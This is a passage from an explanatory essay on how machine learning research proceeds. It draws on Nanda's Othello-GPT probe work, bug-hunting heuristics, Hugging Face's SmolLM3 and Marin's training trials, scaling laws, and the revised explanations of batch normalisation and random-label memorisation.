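- **Distillation.** The researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and collects enough evidence to convince a sceptical outsider.

In Nanda's account, the textbook method describes the middle of a project. Nanda thinks newcomers often get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis, when they are still exploring and don't yet know what to ask. The middle stage is only roughly confirmatory research, because researchers often have to go back to exploring when a result makes no sense. Nanda recommends choosing any individual examples at random during this stage to limit cherry-picking.

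He also warns that the usual picture of hypothesis testing is misleading during exploration, because it assumes people can list all the hypotheses. He would normally put most of the probability on an explanation nobody has thought of yet.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a researcher has two hypotheses, A and B, and gives each a 20% chance of being true, which leaves 60% for everything else. An experiment produces a result that had a 90% chance of occurring if A is true and a 10% chance if B is true. Someone who considers only A and B will conclude that A is 90% likely. But if the unlisted explanations would have produced this result half the time, the calculation by Bayes' rule is

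P(A | result) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%.

The experiment still favours A over B by nine to one, which is why Nanda finds such comparisons useful, but it doesn't establish A. The figure of one half is a guess, since nobody can work out what an explanation they haven't thought of would predict.

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn reach a similar view from the history of science in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They point out that a physicist of the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics. Researchers in a mature field can often find a single number for which two competing theories predict different values. Interpretability researchers still argue about their field's most basic concepts, so Olah and Jermyn want them to spend more time looking at rich, unsummarised data. Their own group, for example,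 tried a change to a method for extracting interpretable features from a network. The summary statistics looked promising, but the researchers then inspected the features themselves and found that the statistics were misleading.

One worry is that people see patterns in anything. Olah and Jermyn answer that some patterns are so detailed that they cannot be noise or a product of the instrument, which they call the signal of structure. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century, he needed no error bars, and it wouldn't have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens first. This is a good argument against chance, but a weaker one against other sources of structure. Olah and Jermyn mention methods that produce striking pictures, supposedly of what a network attends to, that mostly reflect the image fed into the network. To rule out every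 such source, a researcher needs a list of them, and so faces the problem of unlisted hypotheses again. Even a genuine signal shows only that there is something to explain.

*Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* warns against keeping a hypothesis too long without testing it, whereas Nanda worries about people who want one too soon. The author describes new researchers who read a few papers, form an ambitious hypothesis and plan for months, then discover that the components don't work as expected. The author had made the same mistake, spending a month on networks with a tree-like structure because language seemed obviously tree-shaped. Most of that month went into code instead of experiments. In another project, several months were lost on a technique that impressive papers had recommended. A colleague later found that many versions of the technique, including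 the one used in the project, often failed on a tiny artificial problem. The author advises researchers to look for whatever could make a project fail and test that first, on a toy example if possible.

The same essay describes the opposite mistake, in which a researcher stops asking why anything happens, trusts only results, and makes small gains through something close to blind search. In Klahr and Dunbar's terms, a researcher who makes either mistake searches in only one of the two places. The author thought that people in AI safety tended to plan too much, and that academic and industry researchers tended to explain too little. In December 2024, the author still agreed with the advice but thought it less necessary, because AI safety research had become much more experimental.

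### One weekend with an Othello network

One of Nanda's projects shows how these stages can work. In the board game Othello, two players, Black and White, place discs and turn over each other's. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of moves, and found that it had learned to keep track of the board. They found this using probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. A probe that could combine the activity in complicated ways could detect whether a square held a black disc, a white disc or none, but a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, could not do this well.

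That was a surprise, because many interpretability researchers expected networks to store such information in a form that a linear probe could read. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* shows that the network does store the board linearly, but in terms of "my colour" and "my opponent's colour", where "my" refers to the player about to move. The earlier result had seemed to mean either that the expectation was wrong, at least for this network, or that something had gone wrong with the probes, but neither explanation was right.

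The hypothesis explains why the linear probe failed. For a square with a disc on it, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1 and white when it is −1. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* but not their product. A linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *d*, and training must find values of *a*, *b* and *d* that make this total positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

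- The black cases are (*m*, *t*) = (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Their totals add up to 2*d*, so *d* must be positive.
- The white cases are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Their totals also add up to 2*d*, so *d* must be negative.

No choice of weights can do both. A more complicated probe succeeds because it can multiply *m* by *t*. Predicting *m* instead is easy for the linear probe.

This is abduction in Peirce's sense, because the surprising failure would be expected if the hypothesis were true. The hypothesis also led to two new predictions, that a linear probe for relative colour would work and that adding the right quantity to the network's internal activity would change which moves it makes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report that both were correct.

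Nanda kept the theory that networks store such things linearly and changed the labels that people had used to look for them. In the biologists' terms, he correctly blamed the method. In Schunn and Klahr's terms, he made the discovery by searching for a way to represent the data. The case also supports his warning about lists. Someone who tested "linear" against "not linear" with black and white as the labels would have confidently reached the wrong answer, and more data would have increased their confidence.

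Nanda did most of the work in about 20 hours over a weekend, as an experiment in doing research quickly. The paper's abstract presents the idea and the evidence for it but doesn't mention the weekend, which is normal for an abstract. Nanda published a separate narrative of how the work had gone, which he admits is slightly stylised, along with the code he wrote as he went.

### When a surprise is a bug

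The surprising Othello result was real, but people who do this work say that most surprising results are not. Leo Gao advises researchers who are surprised by one of their own experiments to start by assuming an 80% chance that a bug is to blame. They should fit a theory to the data only after ruling out bugs, and even then they may have missed one. One reader replied that in several experiments he had incorrectly wired up attention, the central component of modern language models, and concluded that it didn't do much.

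The biologists' record gives some support to Gao's 80% figure. They offered theoretical explanations for 27 surprises at first and for 51 when surprises recurred. Some results may be in both groups, so between 51 and 78 of the 223 surprises received such an explanation, and 65% to 77% did not. These figures count what the scientists said rather than the mistakes they found, and Gao's 80% is a rule of thumb that wasn't derived from data. Still, two quite different kinds of experimenter seem about equally suspicious of a first surprise.

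Machine learning researchers can't fix this kind of mistake just by repeating the experiment, though. A biologist may set the incubator correctly the second time, but a program that is run again still has the same bug, and with the same seed it will often give an identical result. Running it with new seeds shows whether the surprise was seed noise, but doesn't correct a mistake in the code.

In odds, Gao's rule starts a researcher at four to one in favour of a bug. Suppose that a rerun with new seeds gives the surprising result again 95% of the time, whether or not there is a bug. The odds stay at four to one however often the researcher repeats it. Now suppose a colleague writes the program again from scratch, and that the surprise would reappear 90% of the time if it were real but only 10% of the time if it came from a bug in the original code. If it does reappear, the odds become

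4 × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.44,

or about a 31% chance of a bug. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds generally. A repetition counts for more the less it shares with the original. It can share more than code, as the Othello case shows, because a colleague who rebuilt the linear probe with the same black and white labels would have got the same misleading failure. Running the program on a toy problem with a known answer is another check, and often a cheaper one.

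Jack Morris, an AI researcher, worries more about results that please researchers than about the surprising ones that Gao's rule covers. In *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, Morris (2026) writes that most good results come from a bug, because the researcher measured something incorrectly and then believed it. A researcher who hoped for an improvement and got one may not be surprised at all. If people look for bugs only when a result is unexpected, they will remove the bugs that contradict their ideas and keep the ones that support them. The biologists ran the same risk when they moved straight on from results they had predicted.

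Bugs can hide good ideas too. Gao notes that a good idea can take many attempts before it works, so one failed run is weak evidence against an idea, much as one unexpected result was weak evidence against a biologist's theory. But this gives researchers no obvious point at which to stop. *Touch reality as soon as possible* expresses regret at not having counted the trouble with the tree-structured networks as evidence against the idea, and blames the feeling that no other idea would come along. Success and failure generally don't teach the same amount, though Morris advises equanimity on the grounds that they do. If nine ideas in ten fail, another failure is roughly what the researcher expected, and a success that survives the search for bugs is much more informative.

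### How far to trust the accounts

Biologists and machine learning researchers both run experiments without predictions, suspect their methods before their theories, and arrive at many of their hypotheses late. But Dunbar observed the biologists directly, whereas the evidence on machine learning comes from researchers' own accounts, and his findings give reasons to distrust such accounts. The biologists often couldn't remember the steps that led them to a concept. They used 99 analogies at 16 meetings, nearly all of them to other biology, but rarely remembered them in interviews afterwards. Dunbar found the meetings a more accurate record of a laboratory's thinking than interviews, papers or even laboratory notebooks. Nanda's saved code is better evidence than memory alone because it shows what he ran, but it can't fully show what he expected beforehand.

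Successful projects are also more likely to get written up. Nanda called his weekend shockingly successful, and an unsuccessful one would probably not have produced a detailed public account. *Touch reality as soon as possible* is a useful exception because it describes several projects that failed. Dunbar's sample has a milder version of the problem. He followed both successful and unsuccessful projects, but he chose laboratories run by scientists who were already famous.

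Most of the machine learning accounts are also advice, which is only indirect evidence of what researchers usually do. People tell others to check for bugs because many don't. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are close to useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough, so he presumably doesn't think most researchers already follow his stages. The advice is more reliable evidence of the mistakes experienced researchers have seen. The advisers also aren't independent of one another. Nanda thanks Olah for comments on the Othello work, and *Touch reality as soon as possible* mentions Nanda's guidance as an example of the same advice.

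The largest gap in these accounts is their coverage of machine learning outside interpretability. An interpretability researcher can take a network that somebody else has trained and run an experiment on it in minutes, so undirected exploration takes little time. Nanda counts this speed as one of the field's big advantages over the rest of machine learning. Listing hypotheses may also be harder in interpretability than elsewhere, since Olah and Jermyn present the difficulty as a feature of a young field without agreed measures. Someone comparing two learning rates has an agreed measure, the loss, and few possible outcomes to consider.

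Morris, who works outside interpretability, gives some reason to think that the pattern extends beyond that field. He recommends attempting a solution first, working on whatever blocks it, and turning to the literature only after running out of ideas. He also quotes a well-known paper by Noam Shazeer on a component of language models, which does not explain why its new designs work and credits "divine benevolence". But Morris is describing experiments that one person or a small group can try in an afternoon. When a single experiment occupies thousands of chips for weeks, nobody can run it just to see what happens, and the teams that train the largest models have had to decide in advance which unexpected results they can risk.

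## How changes to large models are tested and chosen

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of text. SmolLM3, which the company Hugging Face released in 2025, has 3 billion parameters and learned from 11 trillion tokens. It is small by current standards, but training it took 384 GPUs, which are specialised chips, about a month. Few teams could repeat a run like that to compare ten learning rates. Teams instead test each change on short runs that use less computing, estimate its effect at full size, and do the full run once.

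### From a small trial to the final run

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how the team chose almost every part of SmolLM3, and which choices went wrong. The team's rule was to change nothing without first testing that the change helps, because it did not trust reasoning alone. Training on arXiv papers, for example, can make a small model worse, perhaps because their style is so narrow, even though they seem like ideal text for a model that should know some science.

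The team's baseline used the design of Llama 3.2 1B, a proven model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and was trained on 45 billion tokens, which takes a day and a half on eight GPUs. The team then trained another copy with one thing changed and compared the two on loss and a set of benchmarks. A change that passed became part of the baseline for the next trial. The team also tested changes on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the amount used in the final training run.

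One trial tested changes to attention, the component that lets a model use information from earlier tokens. The baseline design has 32 attention "heads" working in parallel, and each head needs some stored numbers for every earlier token. If no heads shared these numbers, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would need 4 gigabytes of memory to store them for a text of 8,192 tokens. Sharing saves memory but may make the model worse, so the team tested how much sharing was safe. A version without sharing would have had over 100 million extra parameters, so they removed two of its 16 layers to keep the comparison fair. Sharing among two, four or eight heads did about as well as no sharing, while sharing among 16 or all 32 did clearly worse. The team chose to share among four heads in SmolLM3, and didn't need to explain why eight heads can share safely and 16 can't.

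SmolLM3's developers also considered other proposals. An optimizer is the rule that uses the slope of the loss to update a model's parameters, and AdamW is the usual one.

| Proposed change | Result of the trial | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use one table of token representations for both input and output | Matched a model with 1.46 billion parameters on all but one benchmark, using 1.2 billion | Accepted |
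| Stop tokens from looking back at unrelated documents in the same training sequence | Almost no difference on short texts | Accepted, because it speeds up training on long texts |
| Add z-loss, a penalty that stops the model's output values from growing too large | No difference | Rejected, because the team's version slowed training |
| Replace AdamW with an optimizer called Muon | Lower loss at 1 billion parameters, but frequent breakdowns at 3 billion | Rejected |
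| Raise the learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.0003 | Slightly better | Rejected, as too risky in a long run |
| Make code 25% of the training text | Worse on English benchmarks | Cut to 10% |

The team accepted two changes that barely affected the scores and rejected two that had improved them in at least one trial. It weighed the scores alongside speed, memory and the risk of a breakdown. The code trial came closest to testing a hypothesis, since earlier researchers had reported that code improves a model's general reasoning. The team saw no such benefit with 10% code compared with none, but kept the code because it wanted a model that could program. It did not need to find out why its result differed from the earlier one.

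A fair trial also needs a well-tuned baseline. Each optimizer has its own best learning rate, so a researcher who tunes a new optimizer carefully and leaves the old one at its standard settings is partly measuring the effect of the tuning. Hugging Face points out that optimizer research takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own search.

Marin, a lab that trains language models in public, tests new data in a more controlled way. It makes several copies of a model that has finished most of its training, then continues training one on the usual text and the others on mixtures that include a new source. Because the copies are identical up to that point, any difference between them must come from the last stretch of training. The teams behind Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did much the same.

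When Marin replaced part of the usual training text for a model with 8 billion parameters with "high quality" sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia, the model's loss on similar text fell but its benchmark scores did not improve. The team attributed this to the sources having few multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, which are common on the wider web. If so, adding exercises should help. A mixture with 15% exercises and 15% high-quality text did beat the usual text, but one with 30% exercises and no high-quality text did worse than the usual text, so the explanation was at best partly right.

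Marin also publishes its failures. Of the 16 experiments with a stated conclusion in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, five found no worthwhile benefit. In one of the five, Marin rejected a theory-derived method of carrying settings from small models to large ones as "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". The list is hand-picked, so five in 16 doesn't measure how often Marin's experiments fail.

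*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin tested data mixtures for its largest model. The team sorted the text into 200 buckets, by 40 topics and five levels of quality. They did just over 1,000 small training runs on different mixtures, rather than testing data sources one at a time, and then fitted a formula that estimates benchmark performance from the share of each bucket. This is systematic exploratory research, much like the kind Steinle describes, in which researchers vary the parameters and look for regularities. No single run tested an idea about why one mixture is better than another.

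The Hugging Face team is confident that a change that hurts a small model won't help a large one, but a change that helps a small model still needs a longer test. Plenty of evidence supports the need for longer tests, including the trouble with Muon. The claim about harmful changes is harder to check, since a team seldom gives a change a full-size run after rejecting it.

### Scaling laws

To predict what will happen at full size, researchers fit a formula to the losses of many smaller runs. The best-known of these scaling laws is

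L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the predicted loss. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and L is the average.
- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- **A** and **a** determine how much a limited model size adds to the loss, and how quickly that amount shrinks as N grows.
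- **B** and **b** do the same for limited data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the five constants from more than 400 training runs at DeepMind. They then trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94.

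A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric mean). According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on infinite data would reach only about 18% on the same text.

The formula also helps a team decide how to split its computation between model size and data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to learn from less text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had concluded that most of any extra computation should go into size. By its estimate, a team with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained the same year, had 175 billion parameters but learned from only 300 billion tokens.

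Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues planned to use about as much computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size. Their formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and a better 1.94 for Chinchilla. They trained Chinchilla to test this, and it beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark they tried. The hypothesis came before the experiment, contradicted the accepted view and could have failed, so it meets even Popper's preference for predictions that the current theory rules out.

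The reason for Kaplan's result took longer to establish. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan's team had not matched it to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's law and then corrected possible causes one after another. Three accounted for the difference. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the model's last layer, used a warm-up that was too long for small models, and not tuned the optimizer separately for each size. Matching the schedule turned out not to be essential, so Hoffmann's explanation of Kaplan's result held up less well than the predictions of the 2022 law.

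The constants held up less well when *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the data points from one of the 2022 paper's graphs and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | a | B | b | Loss at Chinchilla's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |

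They also found that the original paper's margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that small would have required over 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The two fits give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla but divide it differently. With the original constants, limited model size and data add 0.25 to the loss, which a better-funded team could reduce, while with the new constants they add only 0.16. So a formula can predict the total well even if its separate terms don't measure what their names suggest.

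Few teams now follow the Chinchilla proportions, which minimise the compute needed to train a model but don't account for the compute needed to run it afterwards. A smaller model needs less compute to run. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas SmolLM3 was trained on about 3,700. Teams still use scaling laws, but they fit new ones to their own designs and data, including laws for quantities other than the loss.

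The learning rate is one of those quantities. Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the formula behind its learning rate:

learning rate = 0.087571 × tokens^−0.3461 × width^−0.3448 × √(tokens per step)

With 18 trillion tokens, 46.1 million tokens per step and a width of 6,144 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model), this gives a learning rate of about 0.00076. That rate applies to the parts of the model trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The rest of the model uses a variant of Muon, at 13/3 times that rate, or about 0.0033. One person can choose a learning rate for a small model with ten short runs, but at this size researchers extrapolate it from much smaller models.

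### Predicting the loss in public

Most teams describe their predictions after the run, so readers can't tell whether the teams also made predictions that failed. Marin publishes some of its predictions in advance, which is a form of preregistration. It records its experiments as public issues on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone can see what the team wrote and when.

The first large test was a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, although the runs behind the forecast used 300 times less computation than the model. The next test was a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reports that the forecast, fixed before launch, was 2.252 and that the final loss was slightly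 lower. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) puts the error at under 1%.

An error of 1% matters because large models improve by small amounts. On the 2022 formula, lowering the loss of a model like Chinchilla by 1% takes about 70% more computation, if size and data grow equally. Lowering it by 0.2% takes about 11% more. The constants differ for Marin's models, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the first forecast was precise and the second much less so. The second was still precise enough for its main purpose. Marin credits the design of the 129-billion-parameter model with a theoretical 6.7-fold reduction in computation over its earlier recipe, and an error equivalent to 70% more computation could not account for a reduction that large.

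Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. The run had started about two weeks before the announcement and finished on 5 November 2026. Dial's graph of the run shows that the team updated the data mixture during training. Such changes make any prediction harder to judge, because the new data may be the reason the model met or missed it.

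These forecasts meet the textbook standard in that researchers publicly state a number and then run an experiment that could prove it wrong. But they are not hypotheses in Alger's sense, because they don't explain why loss falls as a power of size, or why the exponent is 0.34 in one fit and 0.3478 in another. If a forecast fails, researchers can't tell from the formula whether the cause is a bug, poor data or a real change in how large models learn.

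A formula without an explanation can still be good science. In 1885 Johann Balmer used four known wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off to find a formula that also fitted wavelengths he had not used. Nobody could explain it until Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913. Scaling laws resemble Balmer's formula but are less general, because a machine learning team has to estimate new constants whenever it changes its data or design, while Balmer's constant was the same in every laboratory.

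The loss is also only a rough guide to what people want from a model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that as models grow, the overall loss can fall smoothly while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. Hugging Face gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages only because the next word in Wikipedia is easier to guess. Marin also forecasts benchmark scores, using a second formula that links them to the loss, but errors in that formula can also make the forecast wrong.

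### When a run misbehaves

During a long training run, the loss sometimes jumps upwards, which researchers call a spike. The loss may come back down by itself, or the model may stop learning. The team then has to find the cause while expensive computers sit idle or train a failing model.

The logbook of OPT-175B, a model that Meta trained in late 2021 to match GPT-3, is an early public record of this. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. When the loss diverged, they returned to a copy of the model saved before the divergence and continued at a lower learning rate. They noticed that the divergences coincided with unusually large values in the model's last layer, which helped them choose which copy to use. They also switched to a simpler optimizer partway through, saw progress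 stall, and switched back. The team finished the model this way, but because they made their changes one after another to a single run, they learned little about which ones had been necessary.

Marin struggled with spikes in the loss while training a model with 32 billion parameters in 2025. Trial runs at 22 and 70 billion had gone smoothly. The loss spiked early in the 32-billion run, but it recovered quickly and the model was well ahead of its smaller predecessor for the same amount of computation, so the team carried on. The persistent spikes came at around step 70,000, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

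The team noticed that unusually large parameter updates always came just before the spikes, as other researchers had found. They therefore tried limiting the size of the updates, tightening the limits on the gradients (the slopes that determine the updates), and skipping abnormal steps, but none of these changes made much difference to the underlying problem. The team then tried a restart and a switch to Muon. Marin's token counts show that the final model included no training from either attempt.

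Marin stopped the spikes by switching to a design with QK-norm in the middle of the run, and the model went on to learn from more than 3 trillion further tokens. In attention, the model compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier one, and these comparisons can produce very large numbers. QK-norm rescales the queries and keys before they are compared. Hugging Face had decided against QK-norm for SmolLM3 because other researchers had found that it made models worse at using long texts. The two decisions are compatible because large models are more prone to spikes than small ones. A trial of QK-norm on a small model would therefore have shown mostly its drawback.

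The z-loss penalty shows the same problem with small trials. It made no difference in Hugging Face's trial, and Marin left it out of its 8-billion-parameter model because training was stable without it. Much later, Marin took a copy of that model and lowered the learning rate to see whether this would make it easier to fine-tune (train further for particular uses). Fine-tuning did improve, but the training loss slowly began to rise, and nobody on the team could explain why.

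They guessed that something was wrong with the optimizer's stored state and reset it, but the loss still rose. They then suspected weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, but removing it didn't help either. They reran the training, recorded the size of each part of the model, and found that the parameters of the output layer were growing out of control. If that was the cause, a penalty on large outputs should stop the rise. They added such a penalty, called z-loss, and the loss stopped rising. This is a fairly complete case of the cycle that Peirce described, with a surprise, several suspicions, and tests that most of them failed. But it began with an experiment done for a different purpose, and the team arrived at the decisive suspicion only after taking measurements with no particular suspicion in mind.

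Some large training runs avoid these problems. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned from 17 trillion tokens without a single spike. Two weeks into Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, Hall wrote that it was going "almost boringly well". Both designs include several features meant to keep training stable. Neither run shows which of those features mattered, because testing a feature would take a second full-size run without it.

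### One final run and no control group

In the small trials, the baseline serves as a control group. The final run has no control, because a second run would roughly double the cost and produce a slightly worse model that the team wouldn't use. A single run also doesn't show how much results vary with the random seed, and it tests all the changes together. So when a team attributes the quality of its finished model to a particular change, it is usually relying on the small trials and assuming that their results hold at full scale.

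Teams find substitutes for the missing control. While training SmolLM3, Hugging Face compared it with saved copies of its previous model, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, from the same stages of training. After a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse than SmolLM2 had at that point, even though SmolLM3 was larger and had better data. Its loss curve was still falling and looked normal, so the team might not have noticed the problem without the comparison.

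The SmolLM3 team had tested nearly every difference between their model and SmolLM2. One of the few remaining possible causes was tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model across several GPUs, which SmolLM2 had been small enough to do without. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on SmolLM3's recipe with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The program had given every GPU the same random seed, so different parts of the model had started with matching values. The team corrected the seeds and restarted the run from the beginning.

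The earlier trials at 3 billion parameters hadn't revealed the bug because they all contained it. It affected baseline and variant alike, so the comparisons still made sense. A scaling law fitted only to such runs wouldn't have revealed it either, because it would have predicted the loss of a model with the bug. The team also suspects, but hasn't confirmed, that the bug caused the breakdowns that led them to reject Muon. If so, they rejected a better optimizer because of a mistake in something else. Other teams have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Trinity Large.

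Hugging Face used about 438,000 GPU-hours for SmolLM3's pretraining, the main phase of its training. The final run took 63% of this, more than 100 trials took 26%, and the restart and debugging took the other 11%. At OpenAI, final runs seem to take a smaller share. Epoch AI (2025), a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* that the company spent about $7 billion on computing that year, including $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The estimate relies partly on press reports about the company's finances, and the research money also covered models that were never released, so it doesn't give an exact share for small trials.

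One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face began with a recipe it had already tested on SmolLM2 and made a limited number of changes. A laboratory looking for a new recipe has more to try, with fewer tested choices to rely on. In both cases, the cost of a trial affects which ideas are tested. Hugging Face advises teams to set a deadline for ending experiments and to skip any change that doesn't clearly serve the model's purpose or improve its training. That advice would rule out most trials run only to find out why something works.

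## Five case histories: where the hypothesis came in

When a team doesn't run experiments to test why its technique works, other researchers may do so years later. A single paper therefore rarely shows when researchers explained a finding, but a series of papers on it sometimes does. The five findings below became widely known between 2015 and 2022, and researchers still use or debate them.

### Batch normalisation: the first explanation was wrong

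Each layer of a deep network works on the numbers that the previous layer produces. All the layers change during training, so the inputs to a middle layer keep shifting. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, named this "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training because each layer has to keep readjusting. If they were right, holding the inputs steady should speed up training.

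Training programs process examples in small batches. For each number x inside the network, batch normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation over the current batch and replaces x with

γ · (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

where γ and β are parameters that the network learns, so that it can undo the change if that helps.

Ioffe and Szegedy tried the method on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. An existing network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy, and adding batch normalisation alone cut this to 13.3 million. They then made seven more changes, including a learning rate five times higher and the removal of dropout, and reached the same accuracy in 2.1 million steps. Their best-known figure, a 14-fold reduction, is the combined effect of batch normalisation and these seven changes. Batch normalisation did help make the higher learning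 rate possible, because the original network broke down at that rate.

As the paper presents it, the work on batch normalisation followed the textbook order, but the explanation was only weakly tested. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network on handwritten digits and plotted how one typical value in its last hidden layer varied. Batch normalisation made the value steadier and the network learned faster, but that doesn't show that the steadiness caused the faster learning. Other researchers accepted the explanation anyway. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) treats internal covariate shift as an established problem and proposes another way to remove it. Gal wrote in *The Science of Deep Learning* that the failures of batch normalisation left no hypothesis to revise. That is not quite right, because there was a hypothesis, although it did not predict which networks the method would fail in.

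Three years after the original paper, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether steadier inputs explained the benefit, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of an image-recognition network: a plain one, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise whose mean and spread changed at every step. The noise made the layers' inputs less steady than in the plain network, so if the original explanation were right, the benefit should have vanished. The noisy version trained almost as well as the one with batch normalisation alone, and much better than the plain one. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

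The mean and spread of the inputs may be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much each layer's gradient changed when the layers before it were updated. This is closer to the original worry about constant readjustment. Batch normalisation often made the change larger. In a simplified 25-layer network, the plain version had almost no shift of this kind, while the version with batch normalisation had a lot and still trained much better.

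"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A large training step is safe only if the gradient stays similar along the way. With batch normalisation, the gradient changed far less over a step, nearly 100 times less early in training. This would also explain why the method tolerates high learning rates. Other kinds of normalisation smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much, even though they made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network without normalisation.

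The noise experiment is strong evidence against the first explanation. The evidence for the second is good but less direct, because the team didn't remove the smoothness from a batch-normalised network to see whether the benefit disappeared. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) says the smoothing effect happens "in certain situations" and mentions covariate shift only as the method's original goal. People who used batch normalisation didn't have to change anything when the first explanation failed. Image networks still use it, while the language models of 2025 and 2026 mostly use related methods that normalise each token's numbers separately.

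### Random labels and double descent: an expectation that failed

Statistics textbooks teach that a model with too few parameters misses real patterns, and that one with too many overfits, meaning it memorises chance details of its training examples and does badly on new ones. As models grow, their error on new examples should therefore fall and then rise, in a U-shaped curve. A standard textbook warns that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly". Yet by 2016 people routinely trained networks that had far more parameters than examples and worked well. One common explanation was that something in the networks' design or training limited how much they could memorise.

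In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this by training networks on labels that had no relation to the images. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. They expected training to fail or slow down substantially, but a network with 1.6 million parameters learned the random labels perfectly, with the same settings as for the true ones.

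| Training labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

On ImageNet, another network learned 95% of about a million random labels.

The network and its settings were the same in both rows of the table, but the gap between its scores on training images and new ones was 14 points in the first row and 90 in the second, so the network and its settings alone can't explain the difference. Some existing theories estimated the largest possible gap from how well a network can fit random labels. These networks fit random labels perfectly, which made the estimates useless. Turning on two standard methods for preventing overfitting raised the same network's score on new images by only about three points, so those methods weren't the explanation either.

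This is close to what Popper recommended, because the team had a definite expectation and an experiment that could contradict it. However, they had little to replace that expectation with. They suggested that the training procedure itself favours simple solutions, but showed this only for much simpler models.

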